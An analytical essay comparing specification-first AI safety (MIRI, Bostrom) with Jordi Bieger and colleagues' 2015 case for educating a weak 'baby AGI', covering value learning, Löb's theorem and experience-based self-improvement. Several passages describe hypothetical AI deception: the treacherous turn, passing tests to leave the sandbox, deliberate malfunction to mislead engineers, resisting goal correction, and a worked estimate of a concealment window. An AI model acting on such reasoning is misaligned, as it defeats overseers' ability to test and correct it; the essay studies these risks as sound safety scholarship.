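# Jordi Bieger's case for teaching AI to be safe, compared with specifying its values first

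## What it meant to specify a machine's values before building it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can handle a wide range of tasks and surroundings, including ones its designers did not foresee. People who study how to make such a machine safe have long disagreed about what they must understand before building one. Some hold that they first need a formal account of what the machine should pursue and why it would pursue it reliably. Others think nobody can work that out without studying working machines, so they favor starting with a weak machine and educating it.

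The view that a machine's values should be specified before it is built is held mainly by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2001) gave an early version of it when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) developed the case at book length, and *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) turned it into a research agenda for MIRI. *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, Thórisson and Wang, 2015), a four-page paper from Reykjavik University and Temple University, makes the case for teaching AI to be safe.

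The MIRI and Bostrom view can be called *specification-first*, because it holds that a formal account of a machine's goals and reasoning should come before the machine. MIRI did not propose writing out human values by hand, despite what the name might suggest, and its researchers explained at length why that would fail.

### The worry that both sides discuss

A machine that can do AI research can work on its own software or acquire more hardware, and each improvement may make the next one easier. The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. In the extreme version, which Bieger and colleagues call the "fast takeoff" hypothesis, a machine of roughly human ability becomes far more intelligent than people in days, hours or even seconds, before anyone can react.

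Whether that would be bad depends on the machine's goals. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only as a means. Yudkowsky, who called them supergoals and subgoals, gave the example of getting into the car to drive to work, and driving to work to make money. An instrumental goal gets all its value from the goal above it. If reaching some state A is worth 14.81 to an agent, and an event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, then E is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the agent learns that E no longer leads to A, E loses that value.

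Very different final goals share some of the same means. A machine whose only final goal is to compute digits of pi has a reason to acquire processors, because more processors mean more digits. It also has a reason to stop its operators from giving it another goal, because it would then compute fewer digits. None of this requires malice or a lust for power. Soares and Fallenstein see no reason to expect those in a machine that lacks our evolutionary history, or to expect a human sense of fairness or compassion. They conclude that most goals would put a sufficiently capable agent at odds with people and give it incentives to deceive its operators and resist correction.

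This argument is more about what would serve a goal than about whether a particular machine would act on it. Bieger and colleagues doubt that a machine with limited knowledge and many goals to balance would ever follow the reasoning through. But if the argument holds, it creates a problem of timing, which Bostrom made central. A weak machine may be unable to represent concepts like "justice" or "well-being", so nobody can yet give it those goals. By the time it can represent them, it may be strong enough to refuse a change of goals. The builders therefore need a way to instill the right goal early, before the machine understands it.

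### MIRI's agenda

Soares and Fallenstein divided the problem into three challenges. The first is to design an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has. The second is to specify beneficial goals formally. They expected designers to get things wrong, so the third is to design an agent that helps its programmers fix its design, even when it could stop them.

Advocates of specifying values first argue that building something promising and testing it thoroughly is not enough, because tests cover only the possibilities that their designers thought of, and a machine more capable than the designers will have others. Their main example is an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which generates candidate designs and keeps the ones that score well, had to produce an oscillator. Its solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio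 and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this solution in a simulation containing only the features of a circuit board that seemed relevant.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gave two further reasons why testing alone could not justify confidence. If the people who assemble the training data forget something that matters, they will probably forget it again when they write the tests. And a machine that detects it is under observation, and predicts that its operators would disapprove of its goals, has an incentive to pass, because passing gets it out of the test environment. More testing of the same kind does little to solve either problem. Soares still considered testing essential for catching early bugs.

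Soares and Fallenstein also wanted a "formal understanding", which for them meant a precise statement of the problem the system should solve and a precise account of why this particular system, with all its shortcuts, should be expected to solve it. The second part has to wait until there are practical systems, but they argued that the first was theoretical work people could start on in 2014.

They explained the difference with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized solution. It starts with a tree that has the current position at its root and a branch for every legal move, then for every reply, until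 each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The moves are then evaluated backward from the ends, assuming that each player picks the best branch, until every move at the root has a value.

No computer can build the full tree for chess, but the tree defines what a good move is. A practical program looks some way ahead and scores the positions it reaches, for example by counting pieces. That score is an estimate of the value the full tree would give the position. Soares and Fallenstein argue that without that definition, it would be hard to justify confidence in any rule of thumb about chess, however well the rule had done so far.

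The analogy is good on what a definition buys. It is weaker as a reason to think that general intelligence has one waiting to be found, because chess comes with fixed rules and an exact test for checkmate, and the world does not. Soares and Fallenstein knew how much was missing, and most of their agenda is a list of it:

- A chess program stands outside the board, but a machine in the world is part of what it must model. Which possible worlds should it consider?
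- A deterministic program will take exactly one action. What does it mean to ask what would happen if it took another?
- A reasoner can know exactly how a complicated contraption works and still not know where the ball will come out, because it has not had time to calculate. How should it assign probabilities in that position?
- A machine that improves itself must judge successors smarter than it is, without being able to check everything they would do. On what grounds can it trust them? (Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, makes this harder than it sounds.)

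The third question matters for the comparison with Bieger because his case rests on real machines being *resource-bounded*, meaning they must act with too little knowledge, time and computing power to find the best answer. MIRI had itself listed reasoning under limited computation as an unsolved problem.

Soares and Fallenstein conceded that in many fields application has come before theory. They feared that someone might likewise reach superhuman ability with poorly understood methods, and only then look for a way to make the result safe. They also did not think people could leave the whole problem to the machines. An AI that was a capable engineer could usefully improve computer vision even if its own vision started out poor, but an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers could not safely be asked to design an AI without that incentive.

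### Writing values, learning values and proving things

"Specifying a machine's values" can mean writing the values out by hand or specifying a procedure by which the machine learns them. People also conflate both with proving that a design has some property. Much of the confusion about MIRI's position comes from treating these three separate tasks as one.

Bostrom thought it hopeless to write any plausible human value into code by hand. A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness must define happiness, because programming languages have no such term. Defining it through other human concepts only postpones the difficulty, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

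Soares showed what goes wrong with shortcuts to specifying values. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had suggested training a simple system to recognize happiness from faces, voices and posture, and then building a powerful machine to bring about as much recognized happiness as possible. Soares pointed out that the most efficient way to do this is to manufacture vast numbers of tiny animatronic figures that set off the recognizer. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.) The goal depends on the number of happy-looking objects but not on their size or moral worth, so a strong optimizer will push those to whatever extreme raises the number. Patching does not help much. If designers forbid animatronics, the machine may drug people, and if they also forbid drugs, it may stimulate people's brains directly, because its goal is still the highest count.

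Soares's alternative was *value learning*, in which a machine uses a procedure specified by its designers to infer what to value from data or people. People can build a system that learns to recognize cats in a video from labeled examples, even though nobody can write down a rule that picks them out. Perhaps they could do the same for good and bad outcomes. Yudkowsky was thinking along these lines in 2001, when he denied that the job was to write "endless lists of proscriptions" for machines to obey. He cared more about building an AI that could learn what is good and would want to. Given such an AI, he thought, a programmer answering its questions on gut instinct might do well enough, though he stressed the "might".

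Bostrom gave the idea a formal shape. Imagine a machine whose final goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. It does not know what the letter says, but it can make informed guesses and improve them. In symbols, it chooses the action *y* that maximizes

Σ_w P(w | E, y) × Σ_U U(w) × P(V(U) | w)

*E* is the machine's evidence, and *w* is a way the world might turn out. Each *U* is a candidate set of values that scores every such world, and *V(U)* is the statement that *U* is the right candidate, the one in the envelope. To evaluate an action, the machine scores each possible world by every candidate, weights the scores by how likely each candidate is to be right, and weights the worlds by how likely the action is to lead to them.

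A small example shows why this appealed to people worried about safety. Suppose the machine gives a 70% probability to one set of values being right and 30% to another. A drastic plan scores 10 on the first and −100 on the second, while a modest plan scores 4 on both. The drastic plan has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so the machine prefers the modest one. If it can first ask which values are right without lowering its score, its expected score rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, so it has a reason to ask. The answer changes its beliefs about its final goal but not the goal itself.

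Value learning differs from rewarding a machine for good behavior. *Superintelligence 21*, a 2015 reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, imagines an owner who calls certain actions "friendly". A machine built to maximize reward would try to get the owner to say the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something else, and tricking the owner into saying it would only spoil the clue. In the discussion below the guide, one reader objected that the owner's words create the training examples, so a machine might just as well learn that its goal is to get the owner to say the word. Another replied that this depends on whether the machine treats the word as evidence of value or as the value itself. That seems right, and it shows how much depends on *V*. Bostrom did not know how to define it, and said that nobody yet knew how to use value learning to install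 plausible human values.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that a clever enough machine would work out what people mean. In a review that *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, quotes at length, he argued that a machine able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of their morality, and that it was hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. He suggested picking some admirable people, now dead, and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Soares answered this kind of proposal by arguing that a machine could understand what people intend without being motivated to do it, just as people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not give up contraception. Davis's suggestion is a candidate for *V*, but it leaves open how to build a machine that acts on the instruction.

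Bostrom also considered something close to an upbringing. Children acquire their adult values through experience, but he argued that they do so by means of inborn machinery shaped by evolution. Similarly, a newly hatched chick is born ready to attach itself to a suitable moving object, and only the choice of object depends on experience. Copying the human machinery looked unpromising to him, and he left open whether people could design a substitute. This is probably the book's most pointed objection to educating a machine into good values, because the same lessons could leave a differently built learner with quite different final goals.

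Program verification can prove that software meets a stated requirement, but not that the requirement was worth meeting. Soares and Fallenstein called verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable programs but left it off their agenda, mainly because many other people were working on it. They also put off most of the work of aligning real systems, because it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin without working designs. They were willing to leave some of the remaining work to early AI systems, provided people had good reason to trust the results.

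### Where the two sides part

Bieger and colleagues describe the task their opponents set as "exactly codifying our wishes" into the machine's motivational system. That description fits the approach of writing values by hand, which Soares and Bostrom had both rejected. Bieger and colleagues' proposal includes teaching an AGI what to value, for which they cite Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. The paper describes the same kind of learner as Bostrom's formula, one that weighs its actions against a pool of possible values.

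Both sides expected machines to learn their values but disagreed over how much of that learning people must understand in advance. MIRI and Bostrom wanted designers to know beforehand what the machine would count as evidence about values, and why it would not switch the learning off once it could. Bieger and colleagues expected to find out most of what mattered by building weak machines and watching how they turned out.

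## Bieger's argument for educating a machine while it is weak

Jordi Bieger came to AI safety from an interest in teaching. After earning two degrees in artificial intelligence at Radboud University in the Netherlands, he moved to Iceland in 2013 and began a doctorate at Reykjavik University under Kristinn Thórisson. *Artificial Pedagogy*, a notice from the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines, where Bieger had briefly worked, describes his doctoral project as a theory of how to teach artificial learners. Bieger thought learning complex things from scratch was nearly impossible without guidance. He defended his thesis proposal in October 2015, three months after *Safe Baby AGI* came out at a conference in Berlin. Pei Wang, the paper's third author, sat on the committee.

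According to *MSc. J.E. Bieger*, an undated biography from Delft University of Technology, Bieger was at the university while a final-year doctoral candidate at Reykjavik. At Delft he worked on an online platform where large groups debate moral questions. *MOOD*, a paper by other researchers on a prototype, explains that the platform is meant to separate facts from opinions, and whether an outcome is morally acceptable from how many people accept it. Bieger seems to have published nothing later on AI safety, so his four-page paper from 2015 is the best evidence of his view.

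### The argument in five premises

Bieger and colleagues did not number their premises, but their argument rests on five:

1. A general machine is resource-bounded and fallible, however powerful it becomes.
2. Its design and its experience together determine its behavior.
3. It starts with little knowledge, skill or power.
4. It has to go through several observable steps before it can threaten humanity.
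5. Its early teachers strongly influence what it learns and what it values.

They conclude that people can keep such a machine harmless while studying and educating it, and that this is more promising than trying to work out a guarantee of safety beforehand.

The machine is fallible because it could draw infinitely many inferences at any moment and has time for only a few. It also meets things its designers never foresaw, and has to work out for itself what their parts are and how they behave. Two copies of the same design could therefore act quite differently after different lives, and someone who had the full source code could not say in advance how. (The authors infer that no proof of safety is possible for such a system, which is a stronger claim.)

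The third premise is that a general machine will have to learn most of what it knows, because nobody can write down everything a child knows, let alone an adult. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. *Formal Raising* (2026) points out that he traced an adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience, and that he expected a teacher might not fully understand what was going on inside the pupil. Bieger and colleagues applied Turing's idea to safety. A *baby AGI*, a general learning system at the start of its operation, has too little knowledge and too few resources to do much harm.

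A weak machine would need better hardware, better software, more knowledge or more skill to become dangerous quickly, and its developers can monitor and limit each of these. They also decide what the machine encounters first, and Bieger and his coauthors doubt that it would think of using skills it lacks and has never practiced. This claim is hard to reconcile with their definition of AGI as a machine that can handle situations its designers did not foresee. Such a machine will also pick up skills its teachers did not plan, possibly including some they left out on purpose.

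The paper is an argument and contains no experiments. Bieger and his co-authors hold that until people have running AGI systems to study, any proposal about their safety can rest only on "weak conjecture", which must include their own. They also set aside human misuse, a large omission for a proposal about teaching, because a machine that readily adopts its teachers' values will also adopt a bad teacher's.

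### What the developers should do

Most of the practical advice is about what the machine may acquire. Bieger and colleagues say that a machine that can both read and access the internet could gain vast amounts of knowledge, so developers should control when it gets the second of these abilities. (Today's language models learn to read first.) They mention confinement, virtual worlds, resets and monitoring as means of control. Developers should watch for rapid self-improvement, attempts to gather computing power or physical resources, and any study of warfare or subjugation. They should let the machine develop only as far as they are comfortable with, and use what they observe to improve every part of it.

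Bieger and his coauthors write less about the lessons. They say teachers should stress peaceful and effective ways of reaching goals, explain the risks of aggression and the value of relationships, and lead the machine through stages of moral development. They cite Mark Waser, who accepted that AI systems would tend to have certain basic drives but thought the usual list lacked the most important one, a drive toward cooperation and community.

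The paper does not say how developers should judge what level is comfortable, or when they should give the machine more freedom. Later proposals in the same spirit try to fill these gaps. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) recommends "autonomy-supporting parenting", which starts with strong guidance and gradually hands over decisions, beginning in limited domains, so that the machine comes to hold its values as its own rather than merely comply. *Secure Formal Raising* (2026) adds written rules to the upbringing. Hard rules exclude some actions, and declared priorities rank the rest. It starts from a recent plan by Aydin and colleagues to shape a model's values early, alongside its abilities, which lacked an executable specification of what the model should be committed to. So at least some of the people who now want to raise machines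 think a specification is needed as well.

### Teaching as a science

The 2015 paper says little about how anyone would teach a machine, but that was the subject of Bieger's doctorate. He called the field *artificial pedagogy*, the study of how to teach, train and test artificial learners. Bieger, Thórisson and Steunebrink, in *The Pedagogical Pentagon* (2017), divided it into five parts:

- The *learner* has a structure that stays much the same, such as its algorithms and its body, and knowledge that changes.
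- A *task-environment* is a task together with the surroundings in which the learner attempts it.
- *Training* puts knowledge into the learner.
- *Testing* gets information about the learner, by observing what it does.
- *Teaching* means choosing the training and the tests so that the learner reaches some objective within limits of time and money.

"Knowledge" here covers beliefs, skills and priorities, such as feeling that escaping a predator matters more than eating. Changing what a learner wants is therefore a teaching task like any other. Bieger, Thórisson and their colleague Garrett had sorted the available techniques into nine kinds in 2014. The techniques include rewarding progress, breaking a task into parts, demonstrating it, explaining it, and choosing which situations the learner meets.

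In a hypothetical lesson, a teacher wants a household robot to ask before it throws away anything that might belong to somebody. The robot is the learner, and its task-environment is a messy room with the instruction to tidy it. For training, the teacher sets up twenty rooms with handwritten notes among the litter and answers the robot's questions about them. For the test, the teacher puts a jar of odd screws in a new room and leaves. A robot that understood the lesson will ask about the jar, while one that learned only to ask about notes will throw it away.

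If the robot throws the jar away, Bieger and colleagues want the teacher to consider whether it lacked the skill or knowledge, misunderstood the instruction, or did not care to do well. They discuss these causes for learners that perform poorly, but for safety it matters at least as much why a learner performs well. A robot that asks about the jar may have come to care about people's belongings, or it may have learned that its teacher likes being asked.

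### Would people see the danger coming?

No one seems to have replied directly to *Safe Baby AGI*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) does not mention it, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) lists it among several hundred references. The most serious objections to the paper predate it.

One is Bostrom's *treacherous turn*, in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist people. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, imagines how this might happen. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill the wrong people, and engineers reduce both problems by making the systems smarter. Everyone learns from good data that smarter machines are safer, but this is true only of weak machines. Then a team tests a general machine in a sandbox, finds that it becomes more cooperative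 as it gets smarter, and lets it out.

Bieger and colleagues answer that a baby AGI could not charm its keepers or hide its intelligence from them, because it would hardly know anything about people. They add that even in the most grandiose predictions, a machine does not go from fairly harmless to existentially threatening in a single step, so people will have a chance to intervene.

This is convincing about the earliest stage, but less so about the period after the machine has learned to deceive and before it is openly dangerous. Some invented numbers can illustrate how long that period might last. A machine's ability starts at 1 and keeps doubling. At 100 it can conceal things from its testers, and at 1,000 it is dangerous.

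- It reaches 100 after log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 doublings. Up to there, the testers see what the machine is really like.
- It reaches 1,000 after log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 doublings. For the last 3.3 of them, the testers may see only what the machine wants them to see.

If every doubling takes a month, the doubtful period lasts more than three months. If instead the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the machine needs almost two months to reach 100 and only about 13 hours more to reach 1,000.

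The order of the thresholds matters most. If concealment became possible only at 2,000, the testers could see the machine's true behavior until it reached the danger point. Bieger's advice to stop at a comfortable level would work in either case, as long as the developers knew where 100 was and stopped before it. The paper gives them no way to find out where it is. They could watch for early attempts to deceive, but that helps only if the first attempts are clumsy.

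*Treacherous Turn* quotes a 2016 argument by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel that a machine with limited resources will find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies soon become complicated to maintain. His scenario, sometimes called the "sordid stumble", fits Bieger's premise that real machines have limited resources. But a machine might only have to hide what it would do if nobody could stop it. It has to learn what its teachers approve of to be useful at all, and it can act on that knowledge for as long as doing so serves its own goals.

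Bieger and colleagues also doubt that a revolt would be worth the risk. A failed attempt could get the machine destroyed, and even researching a revolt might reveal its intentions. It also could not know whether a more powerful AI was lying in wait. These are good reasons not to rebel early, but they are equally good reasons to behave well until success is likely, which is what Bostrom feared. Some machines might also have no reason to fear destruction. Bostrom describes one that malfunctions on purpose to teach its engineers a false and reassuring lesson, because it expects them to give its successor similar goals and trust that successor more.

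Another of Bostrom's cases is harder for Bieger's argument, because the machine has nothing to hide at first. Its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, the only way to do that is to be helpful, pleasant and profitable, and it gets better at all three. Then it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then, it passed every test without deceiving anyone. To catch the problem, the testers would have had to find out what its goal was, which they could not infer from its good behavior.

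### Would the lessons take?

The other old objection concerns the influence of teachers. In 2008, seven years before Bieger's paper, Yudkowsky argued against trying to make a machine kind by giving it kind parents. He called the mistake the detached lever fallacy, after a science fiction story. In the story, a captain pries off the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and takes it home, and the captain's own ship can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery behind it.

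Yudkowsky thought a loving upbringing was a lever of this kind. Like Bostrom after him, he held that it works on children only because of machinery they are born with, which people overlook because every child has it. He compared this with an animal that grows a fur coat when the weather turns cold. An observer would credit the cold, but the animal needs more genetic machinery than one with fur all year round, because it must also sense the cold and respond by growing fur. Similarly, he argued, it is harder to build a machine that becomes kind when people treat it well than one that is kind regardless, so designers who can't build an unconditionally kind machine can't count on upbringing to produce a kind one. A loving upbringing would not change the goal of a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

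One reader objected that responding to more conditions does not always require a more complex system. A program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13, and perhaps a general learner would learn kindness along with everything else. The objection seems right about knowledge and skills, because a learner that makes arithmetic mistakes will run into problems and can correct itself. It is much less convincing about final goals, because a paperclip maximizer could learn everything about kindness without finding anything wrong with wanting paperclips.

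Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AGI modeled on the human brain, makes a more recent version of the objection. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. He thinks a machine would need both suitable social instincts and suitable life experience to end up with values like ours, so the first job is to work out how those instincts operate in people.

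Byrnes guesses that, with the instincts in place, growing up in a human family would probably work, but he doubts it would be practical. A machine running a thousand times faster than a brain could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. Thousands of hours of conversation at human speed would take up most of its training time, and teams that skipped them would get ahead. He suggests the machine might instead learn mostly by watching videos of people.

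Byrnes also points out that grown children who move to a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them, and a machine that keeps learning may do the same after its upbringing ends. This puts two of Bieger's premises in conflict, because if experience shapes behavior, so does the experience that comes after the teaching. Byrnes still thinks early experience matters, because a machine might soon do something irreversible or change itself in a way that makes its early desires permanent.

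Everitt and colleagues report that Jilk and colleagues proposed in 2017 to combine instincts and upbringing by modeling AGI on the human brain. People could then use what they know about human drives to foresee dangers and plan the AGI's training. Everitt and colleagues raise the concern that even an exact copy of a moral person's brain might not stay moral with new abilities in new surroundings. A looser imitation might also lack some of the human brain's safeguards.

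Bieger did not assume that machines learn as children do. He and his colleagues warned that there could be many more kinds of artificial minds than human ones, and that theories of human learning usually make assumptions that fail for AI. For example, a teacher who explains by analogy wastes time on a learner that cannot reason by analogy. Anyone who wants to use a particular teaching method therefore has to choose or design a learner that can benefit from it. The 2015 paper likewise discusses the need for attention to experience as well as design. Developers, unlike parents, can redesign the learner. They can build one, teach it, see which lessons changed it, alter the design and start again with a new one.

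That is a good answer to the charge that he overlooked the internal design that teaching relies on. It also makes his claim about teachers more modest, because their influence on a machine's values now depends on what its designers have built. Yudkowsky wanted people to understand that dependence before they built the machine, whereas Bieger would have them discover it by trial and error. His approach requires a test that can distinguish a learner that has become kind from one that has only learned when to act kindly.

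## Whether safety can be proved in advance

If people could prove that a machine would be safe before switching it on, they would not have to rely on such a test. Bieger and colleagues thought such a proof was impossible, because a general machine's design and starting state do not determine how it will behave in partly random surroundings.

Wang, the paper's third author, had already made this argument on his own, with more emphasis on how the machine's goals would change. Bas Steunebrink of IDSIA, an AI lab near Lugano in Switzerland, worked with Thórisson and argued that proofs were poorly suited to a machine that improves itself.

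### Wang's debate with Muehlhauser

Wang set out his view in April 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Muehlhauser proposed speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research so that the first superhuman machine would be safe. Wang replied that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He thought designers could not build a safe AI, just as parents cannot arrange to have only babies who will never become criminals.

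Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a machine starts with goals from its designers and uses its beliefs to derive further goals. Because its beliefs change and are sometimes wrong, the derived goals need not follow logically from the original ones. They can conflict with each other, and the original goals may not always dominate the machine's decisions. To prevent this, designers would have to control everything the machine experiences, which Wang considered practically impossible. Muehlhauser agreed that instrumental goals would adapt, but he thought an advanced machine would protect its final goals because keeping them makes it more likely to achieve them.

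Even if designers could make a machine's goals match a specification, Wang wondered where the specification would come from, since people agree on almost nothing. Muehlhauser had already said that the most promising approach he knew of was a machine that learns human values and "extrapolates" them to what people would value if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were, so he could not tell whether he and Wang disagreed about education. But extrapolation would settle Wang's question only if people who knew more would also agree more.

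Wang's last point was that a machine with the right goals can still do damage out of ignorance in a new situation. Muehlhauser accepted that nobody could predict exactly what such a machine would do, but thought that what it would achieve would become easier to predict as it gained knowledge and resources. His example was a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros* in half an hour, which people can be confident it will do. This is a fair reply about a machine that already knows a great deal, but it offers little reassurance about one that is still learning, which is the kind Wang and Bieger wanted to teach.

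Wang expected controlling a machine's experience to be the main approach to safety, but added that "even that cannot guarantee safety". In the comments below the dialogue, one reader argued that people are terrible at educating children, and that if building an AGI is like raising a child with even less certainty about the result, it sounds irresponsible to try. The reader concluded that Wang had an argument against spending more on safety research but none against spending less on capabilities. Another reader replied that developers could monitor the machine's thoughts and copy the designs that turn out well.

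The first reader's logic seems right. If nobody can guarantee that a machine will be safe, that is at least as good a reason to hold back as to go ahead. Muehlhauser made a similar point when he asked whether people should also make bird flu deadlier to learn about safety. Wang answered only that nobody had the evidence or arguments to justify asking other researchers to slow down.

### Do final goals stay the same?

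Muehlhauser and Wang were talking about different machines. Muehlhauser meant one that judges every plan by its final goals, including any plan to change those goals. In Wang's machine, goals can change without any such plan.

A machine with limited resources may take a long time to learn that an instrumental goal no longer helps. For example, a family might tell its household robot to keep everyone comfortable. The robot notices that people complain about noise and derives the goal of keeping the house quiet. This works well for a year, so the robot gives it high priority. Then the children grow up and invite friends over, and the robot turns the friends away. It still aims to keep everyone comfortable, but it hasn't had the time or the relevant knowledge to check whether quiet still serves that aim.

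A later mathematical result helps clarify the disagreement. It appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2016), a volume of conference papers that Steunebrink, Wang and Ben Goertzel edited. Tom Everitt and three coauthors asked when an idealized agent that can rewrite itself would leave its goals alone. They found that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of changing itself and evaluates the future by its current goals. If it instead used whatever goals it would have by then, it could swap a hard goal for an easy one and count that as success. If it did not anticipate the consequences, it could lose its goals by accident.

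The result supports Muehlhauser for machines that meet both conditions. Wang's machine fails to anticipate the consequences whenever it lacks the knowledge or time, and no realistic machine will always have enough of both. But a machine that becomes more capable may get better at protecting its goals. In that case, its goals could change while it is weak and become fixed once it is strong, and it would end up defending goals that nobody chose.

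### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

To keep its goals, a machine must also ensure that any improved version of itself will keep them. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that would rewrite any part of its own code once it found a proof that the rewrite was useful. A difficulty arises when the rewritten machine will also act on proofs, because the original must then rely on its successor's reasoning.

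Let *T* be a consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem shows that *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only for statements *P* that it can already prove outright. For example, if *T* could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove the false statement 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

The proof uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". Suppose that *T* proves *L*. Then *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". *T* also proves that it proves *L*, so it proves *P*. By the assumption about *P*, *P* is true. This reasoning can take place within *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*". This is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*, and therefore *P*.

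Now suppose machine A reasons with *T* and will switch on its successor B only after proving that B will do nothing unsafe. B also reasons with *T*, and it acts only after proving that the action is safe. A would like to argue as follows:

1. If B takes an action, then *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, everything B does is safe.

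A can establish the first line by reading B's code. But by Löb's theorem, A can prove the second line for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. So A would have to check every action B might ever take. If A could do that, B would not be smarter than A, and there would be little point in building B.

A can get around this by giving B weaker axioms. Let *T*₁ consist of some axioms *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true. A machine that reasons with *T*₁ can approve a successor that reasons with *T*₀. But that successor can approve only a machine with still weaker axioms. A machine that starts ten levels above *T*₀ reaches *T*₀ after ten successors, and each can prove less than the one before, even though it was meant to be an improvement.

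Soares and Fallenstein put this problem on MIRI's agenda themselves, so MIRI's critics did not discover it. They reported partial solutions in simple models, but warned that many of the same obstacles had turned up in early attempts to replace certainty with probability. Practical progress was slow. In its published comments on outside reviews, MIRI quotes a reviewer's observation that one of its papers implemented a reflection principle, a restricted rule for relying on what a system can prove, without discussing any case in which someone had used it.

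The theorem affects a machine that requires proof that its successor is safe and gives that successor its own axioms. People can still prove things about a particular program, because they can use stronger axioms than the program does.

### Improving by experience

Schmidhuber later co-wrote *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016), which gave three objections to relying on proofs, the method behind his own machine. One was Löb's theorem. Another was that a proof depends on assumptions about the world that will always be inaccurate and incomplete. The third was that most researchers asked only how a machine could prove that a change was good, and ignored how it would come up with the change. Finding good changes by proof takes either great foresight from the designers or an impractically long search.

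Their alternative is *experience-based AI* (EXPAI), in which a machine makes many small changes to itself and keeps the ones that work. In the slides *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), Steunebrink wrote that every change should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

The machine stores its knowledge in small pieces called granules, which it uses to make predictions and work out what to do. When something unexpected happens, it adds granules that might explain the event. New granules start with very low confidence, so at first the machine uses them only for predictions. If the predictions keep coming true, it starts acting on the granules. If not, it eventually deletes them. A program called the controller, which the machine cannot modify, combines the granules with the machine's goals to choose actions.

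To compare the two procedures, suppose a robot carries dishes through the living room to the kitchen. It must never be moving when it comes into contact with a person.

If the robot relies on proofs, it first has to think of using the back hall and then prove that doing so is safe. Its axioms are that its sensors detect people 2 meters away, that it travels at 1 meter per second and can stop within half a second, and that people indoors move at no more than 2 meters per second. In half a second a person covers at most 1 meter and the robot at most half a meter, so they are still at least half a meter apart when the robot stops. With this proof, the robot switches to the back hall at once. Weeks later, a child comes down the hall on a scooter at 4 meters per second, covers the whole 2 meters in half a second, and hits the robot before it has stopped. The proof was valid, but its axiom about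 how fast people move indoors was false.

An EXPAI robot would instead add a granule predicting that the back hall is empty after dinner. Each evening it checks the prediction by looking down the hall as it passes, but it stays in the living room. After 30 correct predictions, it is confident enough to consider entering the hall. It simulates the trip, finds no conflict with its constraints, and enters.

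Suppose, though, that the child rides through the hall on one evening in 200. The chance that 30 evenings pass without a scooter is 0.995³⁰, or about 86%. The simulation doesn't help if the robot has never seen a scooter, because it can only simulate what it knows about. So the EXPAI robot will probably start using the hall too, and it may have the same collision. Afterward, it can lower its confidence in the granule and go back to the living room, while the other robot needs someone to correct its axioms. But reverting the change doesn't undo the collision, which is a serious weakness for accidents that people can't recover from.

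Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber relied on teachers, rather than the rating of granules, to keep a machine within its constraints. The teachers would test it under pressure, with tasks it could complete only by coming close to breaking a rule. A teacher might ask the dish robot to clear the table in half the usual time while guests are walking around. The tests would start where failure would do little harm. They would have to take place before the machine became too powerful or capable of deception, so teachers would still have to find out when a machine can deceive.

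Their own argument that an EXPAI machine will keep improving assumes a world that has regularities the machine can exploit and that is "not too deceptive and adversarial". This is an idealized assumption, like the ones they objected to in proofs, though it may be reasonable in a nursery with a watchful teacher.

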